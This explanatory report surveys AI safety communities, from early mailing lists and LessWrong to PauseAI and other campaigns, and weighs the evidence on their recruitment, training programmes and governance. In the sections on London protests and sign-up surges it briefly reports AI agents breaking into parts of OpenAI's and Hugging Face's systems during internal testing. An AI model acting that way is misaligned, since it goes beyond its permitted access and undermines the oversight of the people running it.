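# Grassroots AI safety communities and the attempt to slow the race to AGI

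## What AI safety communities are and how they might slow AI development

AI safety communities are networks of researchers, students, company employees and volunteers who believe advanced artificial intelligence could do catastrophic harm and want to prevent it. The oldest began on mailing lists around 2000. By 2026, the communities included research institutes, university clubs, lobbying groups and street campaigns. Many members try to make AI systems safe while companies keep building them at full speed, while others want companies to slow down or stop building them.

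"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) calls the common view that the field is mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems the "catastrophic conception". The extreme case is existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. AI ethics researchers tend to start from harms that AI systems already cause. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) describes safety and ethics as two dominant but divisive camps.

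*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography in which Ahmed and colleagues observed the AI safety field's forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found close-knit networks that have their own jargon, rely heavily on trust and reputation, and have considerable influence over policy for their small size. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical paper that draws on the same research, adds that these networks have overlapping sources of funding.

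### AGI and the race

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far beyond human ability. AI safety communities fear that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent system aims that people could live with, and that people could not regain control once it exists. A marcher in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* said some experts warn that companies could pass AGI and reach superintelligence within one or two years.

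Politicians use the term "superintelligence" more loosely. In September 2026, the White House said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. So when Trump claimed two months later that Americans had just invented super intelligence, he probably didn't mean a machine more intelligent than humanity.

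The race is the competition among companies and states to build AGI first. Each fears falling behind if it slows alone. The leading companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, described the problem at a protest outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in November 2026. Enikos' *Stop The AI Race* reports him saying that if only Anthropic slows, OpenAI takes the lead, and if only the United States slows, China does.

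Two rivals may both prefer slowing down together to racing. But each considers it the worst outcome to slow down while the other continues. Unless each can check what the other is doing and hold it to a promise, racing looks safer, so both race even though neither wanted that outcome. A company that thinks it is more careful than its competitors has another reason to stay ahead, and that reason gets stronger the more it fears AI.

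All of this assumes that it matters who wins the race. One protester in San Francisco rejected that assumption with a placard about a race towards a cliff. If superintelligence would escape the control of whoever built it, a competitor loses very little by coming second. But stopping alone saves nobody if a rival carries on and causes a catastrophe for everyone, so even people who accept the protester's argument mostly ask for a joint halt.

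Governments show the same hesitation. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States led in AI and would not allow any global regulation to restrain it, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. He and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They also promised more cooperation on AI, days after Washington had further restricted China's access to the technology behind it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. Neither government appears to have agreed to build AI more slowly.

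A pause would halt the training of more capable general-purpose AI. Its supporters usually propose an international agreement, so that nobody has to stop first.

### From mailing lists to street campaigns

The movement's early members wanted to speed up progress towards the Singularity, the moment when technology produces minds greater than ours. On 11 March 1999 a mailing list opened for "Singularitarians", people who hoped to bring it about. Its launch notice, *LIST*, set the aim of reaching the Singularity as fast as possible and limited discussion to practical efforts.

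Next came an email list called SL4, short for "Shock Level Four". Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates its first email to 6 February 2000, though LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* puts the list at around 2001. It split off from an older list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a memoir by one of SL4's members, recalls that the main argument on the list was whether AGI would be safe or dangerous by default. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had started the list, said it would be dangerous.

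By then he had founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins, on 27 July 2000. Until 2006, its stated mission was to *create* a friendly, self-improving AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* traces the institute's later move towards reducing the risk from unfriendly AI. It is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Yudkowsky found that the people on his lists could not reason in the way he thought the problem required, so he set out to teach reasoning first, as a way to produce safety researchers later. From November 2006 he and Robin Hanson wrote the group blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 his posts there were used to start LessWrong, the site around which the rationalist community grew. Around 2013 many core members stopped posting, some because they had found company in person in the San Francisco Bay Area and others because they had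 new projects or blogs of their own. *A Brief History of LessWrong* records that the site declined steadily in 2015 and 2016, when some people declared it dead, and that a new team under Oliver Habryka worked on it from 2017.

By then effective altruism (EA) had arrived, a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. It brought money and university student groups. In Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, under the philosopher Nick Bostrom, shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The SL4 memoirist had thought EA was not for him, but then it "started to eat AI safety" and after about a year he counted himself a member. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) still describes EA as a heavy influence on the field's direction. People from these circles also helped found some of the companies now in the race to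 AGI.

The audience for AI safety arguments changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. MIRI had spent two decades on the technical problem of AI safety, but in 2023 it made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI one of its objectives. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained that technical work was very unlikely to succeed in time, while governments now seemed more likely to act.

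Campaigns for the general public began in the same period. Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group first protested outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels and now has chapters from Canada to Kenya. Stop AI, in the Bay Area, accepts civil disobedience. ControlAI, in London, concentrates on lawmakers. Michael Trazzi's Stop The AI Race has held demonstrations since March 2026 for a treaty between the United States and China, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*. The British group Pull the Plug, which called a march through London for 5 December 2026, has different grievances. Its *Let People Control AI* lists misinformation, surveillance, the taking of copyrighted work and the spread of data centres.

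### Inside and outside

For most of its history, the AI safety movement followed an inside strategy, trying to gain influence through jobs, research and private advice in companies and governments. Groups that follow an outside strategy use public pressure instead, through constituents' letters, protests and campaigns.

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits insiders with results including the transparency rules in President Biden's October 2023 executive order, the British institute that tests frontier models, and requirements in the European Union's AI Act of 2024. Inside the companies, researchers won computing power for safety work. But Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Critics also suspect that companies may employ safety researchers chiefly to look responsible, which they call safetywashing. Felix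 De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that the movement should neither trust the industry nor let it set the narrative.

Sceptics of the outside strategy worry that a mass movement will settle on bad proposals and make the careful people look like cranks. Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, has argued roughly this. The disagreement is partly about whether lawmakers lack expertise or an electoral reason to act. Advisers can supply only the expertise, and a mass movement only the electoral reason.

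### How a small group could slow AI

Whichever strategy a group picks, several things have to go right in sequence. People must join, and enough of them must stay and become good at something useful. The group must then gain leverage over a company or government, meaning the ability to give or withhold something the company or government wants. Finally, that company or government must decide differently, and its rivals must not cancel the effect.

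People who like the idea of an AI safety community may not join because they dislike the work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has said that those who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". Recruitment can also backfire, since a person who becomes convinced that AGI is near and will change everything may try to build it.

Some members drift away, as LessWrong's core did around 2013, and others stay but have the wrong skills. When MIRI turned to policy, a commenter on Bourgon's post asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and their hope of solving the problem could do politics. A few groups did serious harm by holding on to members too tightly.

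Many sincere efforts probably stall because they lack leverage. The members of SL4 had arguments, but no company or ministry needed anything from them. Employees have leverage as long as their employer would struggle to replace them. Voters have it when they are organised well enough on one issue for a politician to see and count them. The AI industry's supporters can also buy leverage. In August 2025, a network of political funds called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates friendly to the industry.

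A community may persuade a government to slow AI development, but the government may not act on its decision, or the next government may undo it. Even if the decision is carried out and lasts, rivals could still continue development.

Persuading the leading developer to wait delays AGI at most until the next developer builds it. Suppose the leader would build AGI in 36 months and the runner-up in 38. If a group persuades the leader to wait six months, the runner-up builds AGI first, in month 38, so the group has delayed it by two months instead of six. In general, if the leader waits *d* months and the next developer is *g* months behind, AGI is delayed by the smaller of *d* and *g*.

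This assumes the runner-up's speed is fixed, which may not be true. While the leader pauses, the runner-up may feel less pressure and slow down, or it may hire the leader's impatient engineers and arrive in month 37. If a national law binds every company in the leading country, *g* becomes the gap to the next country. A treaty that everyone keeps removes the problem, which is why the campaigns are interested in treaties and why Trump's refusal in Shenzhen matters. MIRI published a draft treaty in May 2026, modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

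If each of the five steps had an even chance of success and the steps were independent, all five would succeed about once in 32 attempts. In practice the steps are not independent, because a visible win brings recruits, and one group can train the people who later give another group its leverage. But the calculation shows why success at one step is weak evidence that the whole chain will succeed.

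### Activity, outcome and counterfactual effect

There are three grades of evidence about these groups: activity, outcomes and counterfactual effect. Activity is what a group did, such as holding meetings or signing up members. An outcome is a changed decision, such as a vote that went another way or a release that a company delayed. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the group. Groups mostly report activity, since that is what they can count. For example, the milestones on PauseAI's page are protests, a training event and the growth of its network.

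An invented case shows how much the grades can differ. A group in a mid-sized town signs up 200 members in a year, meets forty times and sends its member of parliament 500 letters in favour of a law on safety tests for large AI models. She votes yes, and the law passes with sixty votes to spare. But she had promised her party that vote before the first letter came. She would have voted the same way without the group, and the law would still have passed, so the group had no effect on it, though its members may have learned something useful for the next campaign. Conversely, an adviser who quietly talks a minister out of a bad bill has an effect but may leave no record of it.

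Members of the movement have argued over a real case of this. In a 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, one commenter thought it obvious that twenty years of groundwork by rationalists and effective altruists had made extinction risk a respectable concern. Another replied that for fifteen years the public had cared far more about the economy and health care, with no sign that this would change as suddenly as it did with ChatGPT. Bourgon also gives ChatGPT's release as an example of what shifted opinion. Perhaps ChatGPT drew the public's attention and the earlier groundwork influenced what people found when they looked into the subject, but there is no way to test the effect of either one alone.

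A proper test of campaigning's effect would take many similar companies or governments, send campaigners to some of them at random, and compare the results. But only a handful of frontier companies and perhaps two governments could settle the race by their choices. Staff, news and arguments move freely between them, so campaigning at one would also affect the others. Other events around the same time could also explain a change. Yeni Şafak noted that the London march of November 2026 came four months after AI agents had broken into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems during internal testing. A lawmaker who changed her mind that autumn could have been responding to either event.

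Campaigns can also take a long time to succeed. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but twenty years passed between the founding of its committee and the 1807 act that banned the trade. It is also hard to tell which group deserves credit for a change. The climate group Insulate Britain blocked major roads and then declared that it had failed. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, credits those protests with making home insulation a public issue, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy.

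Individual steps in the chain are easier to test. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies how to communicate the danger, has tried to measure the effect on readers of an article Yudkowsky wrote for *Time*, but a change in their beliefs is still several steps short of a change in what a government does. The usable evidence for those last steps is mostly circumstantial: whether a lawmaker's position changed after the letters came, whether a group's wording appears in the final text, and what the decision-makers say about it when they have nothing to gain.

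## How groups find and recruit members

People usually join in stages. A newcomer reads something, fills in a form, attends an event and may later change jobs or volunteer on weekends. Groups usually know how many people first showed up, but much less about how many became more involved.

### Reading and reading groups

The oldest way of recruiting members is long-form writing. Yudkowsky's posts on Overcoming Bias and LessWrong reached people willing to read many essays on reasoning, and the next step was usually to read more or leave a comment. This approach favours people who enjoy argument. Nobody knows what share of readers went on to do anything about AI, because nobody can count those who finished an essay and thought no more about it.

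Books reach people who would never find a forum, but groups then have to recruit them. When Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, PauseAI UK held a launch party, one of the social events it uses to keep volunteers active.

People persuaded by what they read could still have no clear way to get involved. In 2021, a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find where to start. The arguments were scattered across the internet and there were no courses, according to BlueDot Impact, the training organisation that grew out of their efforts. The Cambridge group began by running reading groups.

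Student groups mostly reach people at their own universities, and often lead them to a course or a bootcamp. ML4Good runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time. It looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as completing a BlueDot course or attending a university group's events, according to *This summer, four more ML4Good bootcamps are coming to Europe!* (2026).

### Courses and the size of the field

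BlueDot's courses take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or spread over several. Most people start with AGI Strategy and then specialise. The most detailed results come from an earlier course. *2022 AI alignment course* reports that 450 people applied, BlueDot accepted 342, and the course cost £440 per student. The share of participants working on AI safety rose from 5% (18 people) to 37% (123 people).

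BlueDot did the counting itself. It had no control group, so it used people's career plans from 2022 and their answers to a 2024 survey to estimate that 20 of the 105 newcomers would not be in the field without the course. The other 85 would probably have joined anyway, and the course helped them join sooner.

By BlueDot's own estimate, about 6% of the people accepted onto the course entered AI safety because of it. The course cost roughly £150,000, which is £1,400 for each person who entered the field, or £7,500 for each person who entered because of the course.

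Even the figure of 20 depends partly on people guessing what they would otherwise have done. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, quotes Jamie Bernardi, who ran BlueDot's AI Safety Fundamentals programme. Bernardi wrote in 2024 that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so you never find out which of their later steps the course caused.

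BlueDot Impact advertises more than 10,000 alumni and says 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, but BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number now working on making AI go well in the hundreds. Both could be true if many alumni never graduated, or if many of the roles are unrelated to AI, since BlueDot has also taught biosecurity. Thomas-Walters objects that BlueDot does not define an impactful role or give a denominator or method.

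The latest figure for the whole field also comes from BlueDot Impact. Dewi Erwan of BlueDot said in October 2026 that "something like two to three thousand people" work full time on trying to make AI go well. This is a rough estimate by someone who trains people for the field, and "make AI go well" could cover more than safety research. If the estimate is about right, 2,500 BlueDot graduates in relevant jobs would make up roughly the entire field.

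Erwan considers talent the field's bottleneck. Weronika Żurek, whose review of the subject is cited by Thomas-Walters, estimates that research programmes will train 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. Some will be doing a second programme, but the total is still close to one fellow for every person now employed in the field. Żurek thinks the shortage is in senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers. If she is right, training another thousand beginners will ease it only slowly.

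### Research programmes

Research programmes take people who have mostly decided to work on AI safety and give them a supervised project. The most competitive is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security). About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort and about 120 received offers, according to MATS. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest against set criteria. In the track for experimental work, the top 600 or so could apply to individual mentors, who ranked them.

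The scoring formula for that track gives half the weight to research skills, 35% to technical execution and 15% to soft skills. It also multiplies the research score by 0.6 if an applicant's experience is distant from the work on offer. If two applicants get identical marks but only one has a directly relevant background, the one with the distant background ends up 20% lower. That probably suits the mentors, but it favours people who were already close to the field.

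AI Safety Camp is looser and cheaper. One edition had 130 participants on 26 projects, ranging from the inner workings of neural networks to copyright lawsuits, according to the organisers' funding appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*. The camp commissioned the consultancy Arb Research to assess its results. Arb's preliminary estimate was one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. On the camp's budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year, that is between two and 25 new researchers a year.

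The camp paid for this study, though Arb chose a lead evaluator with no connection to the camp. The study had no comparison group, and Arb warns that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, who might have become researchers without it. The cost per researcher who would otherwise have done something else could therefore be much higher.

In the third quarter of 2025 MATS surveyed its alumni, and 123 replied. Again there was no control group. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to answer, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact. It writes that 50% to 80% or more work at AI safety organisations, but its table shows 83% to 100%, depending on the cohort. For one cohort of 18 respondents, the table puts 94% in safety organisations and 100% in frontier companies, so either some employers were counted in both categories or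 nearly everyone had two jobs.

Ryan Kidd of MATS prefers to cite an older survey, in which 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That figure is hard to interpret because it combines the two answers. Thomas-Walters points out that MATS also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen would probably have entered the field anyway. She suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the programme's effect.

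Kidd answers that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into the field faster, rather than to find people who would not otherwise have joined. He also points to organisations that alumni founded. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which he runs, would not exist without MATS. One new organisation could matter more than many placements, and a survey of job titles would not measure that effect.

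### The missing control group

Thomas-Walters audited 17 talent programmes, including these three. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Two gave the response rate of the survey behind their claims, and one gave a full cost per outcome. Kairos, which supports student groups, had just raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" covering around 80 people.

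The richest programmes tended to share the least information. Kidd thinks AI Safety Camp commissioned an outside study because it was struggling to raise money, and that programmes with money had little reason to do the same. He says Coefficient Giving, a large funder, has investigated MATS in detail but never published the results.

These programmes score their applicants and reject most of them, so a control group would be easy to find. Suppose a programme accepts everyone who scores 70 or more. Applicants who scored 69 are probably about as able as those who scored 71. If 60% of those just above the cutoff work in AI safety eighteen months later, compared with 45% of those just below it, the programme's effect near the cutoff is about 15 percentage points. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design, and much of the data for it is on LinkedIn.

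The method relies on scores being too imprecise to separate people near the line, and some evidence supports this. When a senior researcher rated 60 junior researchers and rated them again later, the average barely changed, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two who did best had initially been rated "below average".

There are good objections to the design. Most cohorts are small, so several programmes would have to pool their data. An organiser at ML4Good says it runs its bootcamps mostly for the best three participants, who may achieve more than the other twelve combined, and a study of applicants near the admission cutoff would leave them out. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. Neither claim has been tested. A funder could use the design to decide whether to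 pay for ten more places, but not whether the programme should exist.

Kidd objects that AGI may be only a few years away, that results take 6 to 18 months, and that volunteer mentors won't accept fellows they didn't choose. These are reasonable arguments against admitting people by lottery, but not against looking up what happened to last year's rejected applicants.

Even a perfect comparison would not show whether a fellow got a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have taken, in which case the field has not grown. To find out, someone would have to ask employers who else was on their shortlist. After the audit appeared, ML4Good published its own assessment, with costs and a response rate, and said it would aim for a comparison group next time.

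### Recruiting in poorer countries

These routes also favor people who speak English and have money. ML4Good's European camps teach in English, and participants pay for their own travel, with some help for those who need it.

Organisers in poorer countries have described other reasons people don't join or stay. In 2023 an organiser at Condor Camp, which looks for promising university students in Brazil, wrote that appeals to future generations were poorly received where other problems were plainly more urgent. Professors and other experts in Brazil, India and Mexico had warned newcomers that the field resembled a doomsday cult. After the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, grants became scarce and some organisers had to find other work. Not all of them returned when funding recovered. Young people in these countries often feel they get few chances at a career and can't risk one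 on an unstable field.

Those who do get through often have to move abroad. The same organiser knew of people who emigrated for fellowships and ended up making AI more capable, and suspected that the most talented would have found opportunities abroad anyway. The attention that followed ChatGPT's release made it easier to bring up AI safety and to justify a career change.

### Local chapters

Campaign groups need many people, so they are much easier to join. PauseAI describes the process in six steps. People hear of the group, visit its website and fill in a form saying where they live and how they can help, which makes them members. Volunteers then contact them and suggest a team or a vacancy. Those who agree to give time and sign an agreement become volunteers, and finally they join a team. A count of members therefore includes people who have done nothing since filling in the form.

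PauseAI UK starts a local group once a city has enough keen volunteers. It asks the volunteers to give a standard introductory talk, meet their member of parliament and bring people to protests. The organisers have found that people sign up for a conference more readily than for a march, so they fill the conference first, then invite the same people to a protest held around the same time. Many members have never campaigned before, which PauseAI UK likes because it thinks ordinary newcomers interest journalists and reassure people who avoid politics.

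Pull the Plug recruits from existing movements. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* invites people to choose a bloc, such as climate, anti-racist, trade union or student, and to offer help with anything from art to "action taking". One of its founders also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!*. These recruits may already know how to run a protest, but they also bring their old causes. At a march it held with another group in London in February 2026, a musician told Transformer that he wanted licences for legitimate uses of AI, a much weaker demand than a pause.

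### Surges after alarming news

In the summer of 2026, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sign-ups reached 681 the week Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that superintelligence could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Guardian published these figures in October, in an article that Formosa Deportiva reposted. *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji*, on the Croatian news site Srednja.hr, also credits the 681 figure to the Guardian.

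PauseAI gained nearly as many sign-ups that week as it normally would in seven. Coxon's warning may not explain the whole increase, since PauseAI also held protests in Paris, London and Berlin that week.

The surge reached people a reading list would probably have missed. Emma, a 28-year-old bartender who had never taken direct action before, joined Pull the Plug after both events and was soon filming a disruption at a hotel dinner. When Joseph Miller handed out leaflets outside Brixton station in London, someone stopped to talk every few minutes.

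The Guardian's article doesn't give the number who stayed. Maxime Fournes, who runs PauseAI Global, told the paper that many existing volunteers had suddenly decided to give far more time. For the newcomers, retention could matter more than the size of the surge. If 5% of the 681 were still active a year later, the group would have 34 more volunteers. Seven ordinary weeks with 100 newcomers each would add 70 if 10% stayed that long.

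### The threshold model

PauseAI UK expects people to become worried about superhuman AI mainly because of AI progress, so it concentrates on giving worried people something to do. Its theory is that each person needs a certain amount of evidence before worrying, that these thresholds form a bell curve across the population, and that the evidence passes more people's thresholds as AI improves.

Let *E* be the evidence so far, *μ* the average threshold and *σ* the standard deviation of the thresholds, which measures their spread. In the model, the share of people who are concerned is Φ((*E* − *μ*)/*σ*), where Φ is the proportion of a normal curve below a given point. Here is the result for a country of 50 million adults.

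| Evidence relative to the average threshold | Share concerned | People | Growth from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations below | 0.13% | 67,000 | |
| 2.5 below | 0.62% | 310,000 | 4.6 times |
| 2 below | 2.3% | 1.1 million | 3.7 times |
| 1.5 below | 6.7% | 3.3 million | 2.9 times |
| 1 below | 16% | 7.9 million | 2.4 times |
| 0.5 below | 31% | 15 million | 1.9 times |
| At the average | 50% | 25 million | 1.6 times |

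Early on, a modest amount of new evidence more than quadruples the number of worried people, which is hopeful for a small group. But each further batch of the same size multiplies the number by less, so to keep doubling at regular intervals, a movement needs evidence to arrive faster and faster. PauseAI UK says its protests have roughly doubled every seven months. A critic who counted only the people marching for a pause got about 20, 20, 40 and 150 at four protests and did not see a clear exponential, though four points would fit almost any rising curve.

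The early rows also depend heavily on the exact shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. A logistic curve with the same average and spread resembles a normal curve in the middle but has thicker tails. On the logistic curve, the first step raises the concerned share from 0.43% to 1.06%, which multiplies it by about 2.5, compared with 4.6 on the normal curve.

In the model, evidence is a single quantity that everyone sees and remembers. Real people miss the news, hear rebuttals or get used to the danger, and they worry about different things. Miller's passers-by in Brixton talked about schoolchildren losing the ability to think and sloppy work at the office, while those who brought up AI killing everyone were mainly young. PauseAI UK places these worries on a single spectrum and hopes that people who start with the nearer ones will come to worry about extinction, though some may not.

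The model leaves out people's responses to one another. Coxon's resignation revealed no new ability in any AI system, yet sign-ups jumped, perhaps because an insider had given up his job over the danger. A later fall in weekly sign-ups wouldn't refute the model, because it predicts the total number of worried people and sign-ups measure only new arrivals. A better test would be whether people who signed up in the frightening weeks were still worried months later.

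The largest omission is how people go from worrying to acting, which PauseAI UK regards as its job. Even if only 0.13% of adults in a country of 50 million were concerned, that would be 67,000 people. About 150 people marched with PauseAI in London in February 2026, or one for every 450 concerned adults in that estimate.

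## What keeps a group working together

In one week of September 2026, 681 people volunteered for PauseAI. Each of them needed somebody to get in touch, suggest something to do and still be there a few months later. Some AI safety groups rely on friendships for this, while others hire staff or adopt a charter. The choice affects who makes decisions, who pays for them and whether anyone can take over when the founder gets tired.

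### Six ways to run a group

The oldest kind of group is the informal social scene. On SL4 and LessWrong, people gained influence because others liked what they wrote. When LessWrong's core members gradually left, nobody was responsible for finding replacements.

A staffed non-profit usually has a board that can appoint a new director, and it has salaries to pay. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supported PauseAI US, which has three employees, but gave it nothing in its main 2024 round. Elmore (2024), in *AMA PauseAI US needs money*, wrote that this caught her off guard because she had never needed to do much fundraising.

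Online networks require less commitment. MicroCommit gives supporters small tasks, and AISafety.com, a directory of the field, lists projects that need help. It receives about $100,000 a year from the same fund and has one full-time employee, one part-time employee and many volunteers. This arrangement is cheap, but volunteers can easily stop helping. One entry on the site's *Volunteer projects* page has the status "Seeking owner".

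The Torchbearer Community, launched in 2025, wants more commitment from its members. Its founders, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who also founded the AI start-up Conjecture, thought lawmakers needed to hear about extinction risk from ordinary citizens as well as experts. In the group's *Coordination takes a team*, they also describe looking for a community that shared their values and not finding one. The group plans to take up other issues later, which could give members a reason to stay if AI legislation stalls, or could split them.

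The table compares these structures with the student society, the federation and the local volunteer team. Humans in Control, an American campaign for limits on AI, builds local volunteer teams.

| Structure | Who decides | Who pays | How leaders are replaced | How it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal social scene (early LessWrong) | Whoever has the best reputation | Members, mostly in time | Nobody arranges it | Core members left and the site declined |
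| Student society (Oxford's AI safety group) | That year's organiser | Organisers, in unpaid time; some groups get grants | A handover each year | Few members wanted to lead, or were suited to it |
| Staffed non-profit (PauseAI US) | The director | Donors | Usually the board appoints someone | A regular funder gave nothing |
| Federation (PauseAI) | The centre sets the mission and message; chapters decide the rest | Donors, and members' fees in France | A board at the centre; chapters train successors | A shared name caused trouble, and money nearly ran out |
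| Online network of small tasks (AISafety.com) | Staff and project owners | One fund | The site advertises for a new owner | A project had no owner |
| Local volunteer team (Humans in Control, PauseAI) | The team, within limits set by staff or the national group | Volunteers in time, donors for staff | The leader trains others | Some PauseAI groups ended when one or two people got busy or moved |

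### Leaders nobody chose

In a 1970 talk later published as *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, the American feminist and political scientist Jo Freeman argued that every group has a structure, even if its members don't acknowledge it. Many women's liberation groups of the time had rejected formal leaders because they associated leadership with domination. But their members still differed in talent, confidence and free time, and some were friends.

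Friends talk between meetings, so they may have partly settled a question before the others hear of it. They also listen to one another more. Newcomers don't know how decisions happen and may not realise there are any rules to learn. Freeman called such a circle of friends an elite, though she didn't think they were conspiring. The group hadn't elected them, so it couldn't vote them out. Journalists who needed somebody to quote made things worse by choosing spokeswomen themselves, and other members then resented those women.

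Freeman wanted groups to give people specific jobs, hold them to account for the results, rotate the jobs and share information widely. She accepted that an informal group could work well if it was small, its members were alike and in constant contact, and its task was narrow and needed little specialised skill.

Freeman's evidence was mainly her own experience of the movement, so it shows how hidden leadership can arise but not how often. Early AI safety circles met some of her conditions, since they were small and talked constantly, but their task was broad and much of it needed rare technical skills. Ahmed and colleagues observed in their ethnography that these circles relied on trust and reputation, as Freeman's argument would lead us to expect. On forums like LessWrong, unlike in the groups she knew, anyone can read old arguments and see whose posts people admired, but newcomers still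 can't see what those people said to one another in private.

Having official leaders doesn't fully solve the problem. By 2025, PauseAI had international teams, each with a leader and a document setting out its responsibilities. A leadership group of around twenty people set the overall direction, but different members came to each meeting, so decisions depended partly on who attended.

PauseAI now advises local organisers to make clear in advance whether a decision needs unanimity, a majority vote or only the approval of whoever runs the meeting. It also suggests recruiting friends and going for drinks after meetings. Both suggestions seem sensible, but the friendships that keep people coming back can also create the kind of inner circle Freeman described.

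### A student organiser's mistakes

A student ran Oxford's AI safety group for a year and later published an account of what had gone wrong. The student was already busy and wasn't excited about the role, but took it because nobody else seemed likely to. The student warns that the other organisers might disagree with all of the account.

The new organiser mostly kept the previous year's plan, because that was easier than writing a new one and the organiser assumed smarter people had thought it through. But student groups had tried few approaches to AI safety, so the plan drew on little experience. Writing a new one might also have helped the organiser care about it.

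The group put on a series of talks that took a lot of work, although its keenest members would have come to the socials anyway. It was slow to cut the talks because it had already put effort into them and because nobody had decided in advance what result would count as failure. It also tried to attract philosophers, economists and engineers at the same time, and did a mediocre job for each.

Managing other students was awkward because none of them had joined to work for a boss. They did excellent work on projects they loved, but the organiser, who didn't like to assign dull jobs, usually put up the posters, booked the rooms and kept the attendance lists.

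The group had set out to attract technical students interested in research. When it needed a new leader, many of its clever members thought research was cooler and higher-status than running a society. The handover went very well, but the organiser put that down to luck and wished the group had started looking for successors a year earlier.

Student societies have to hand over to new organisers every year. If each handover has a four in five chance of going well, the chance of five good ones in a row is about one in three. Recruiting one or two people who enjoy organising would improve those odds, even if they never do research.

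### PauseAI becomes a federation

PauseAI started as Joep Meindertsma's Discord server, with weekly calls for volunteers. People then started groups in their own countries, and volunteers still run most of them, according to PauseAI. In September 2025, a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid jobs. PauseAI then had just over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries.

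That December, Maxime Fournes, who had built the French chapter, became chief executive with a small paid team, and Meindertsma joined the board. Senior volunteers now advise through a council. PauseAI Global (2026) set out the new arrangement in a charter dated 26 March.

*Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a June 2026 funding appeal by Fournes and Matilda da Rui, deputy director of PauseAI UK, explains how PauseAI divides authority between its centre and its chapters. Every chapter accepts a common mission, set of values, public positions and code of conduct. It can add to these but not contradict them, and it decides nearly everything else itself. Requests from the national press go to the communications director. Chapters use the PauseAI name under a licence that the centre can withdraw. When the appeal was published, the centre was also taking ownership of their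 web domains and social media accounts.

If a chapter began to advocate violence, PauseAI Global could take away its name and eventually its website. It has much less power to make a chapter do something, because volunteers can stop volunteering. In Germany, the national group tries to make local groups less fragile. An experienced volunteer travels to a new city, helps run the first event and brings the local group into a monthly call. If the local group's leader leaves, the national group tries to keep it going.

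The licence doesn't cover PauseAI US, which is a separate organisation, though an older version of PauseAI's website listed it as part of the network. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* reported that PauseAI Global and PauseAI US had "recently split acrimoniously" and took Global's side. One commenter on the June appeal pointed out that people would keep giving each organisation credit or blame for what the other did. Another refused to give Global any money while it shared a name with PauseAI US, and accused the US director of making personal attacks on him and others. An employee of PauseAI US replied that she was confronting people who join AI companies by telling them that doing so is wrong.

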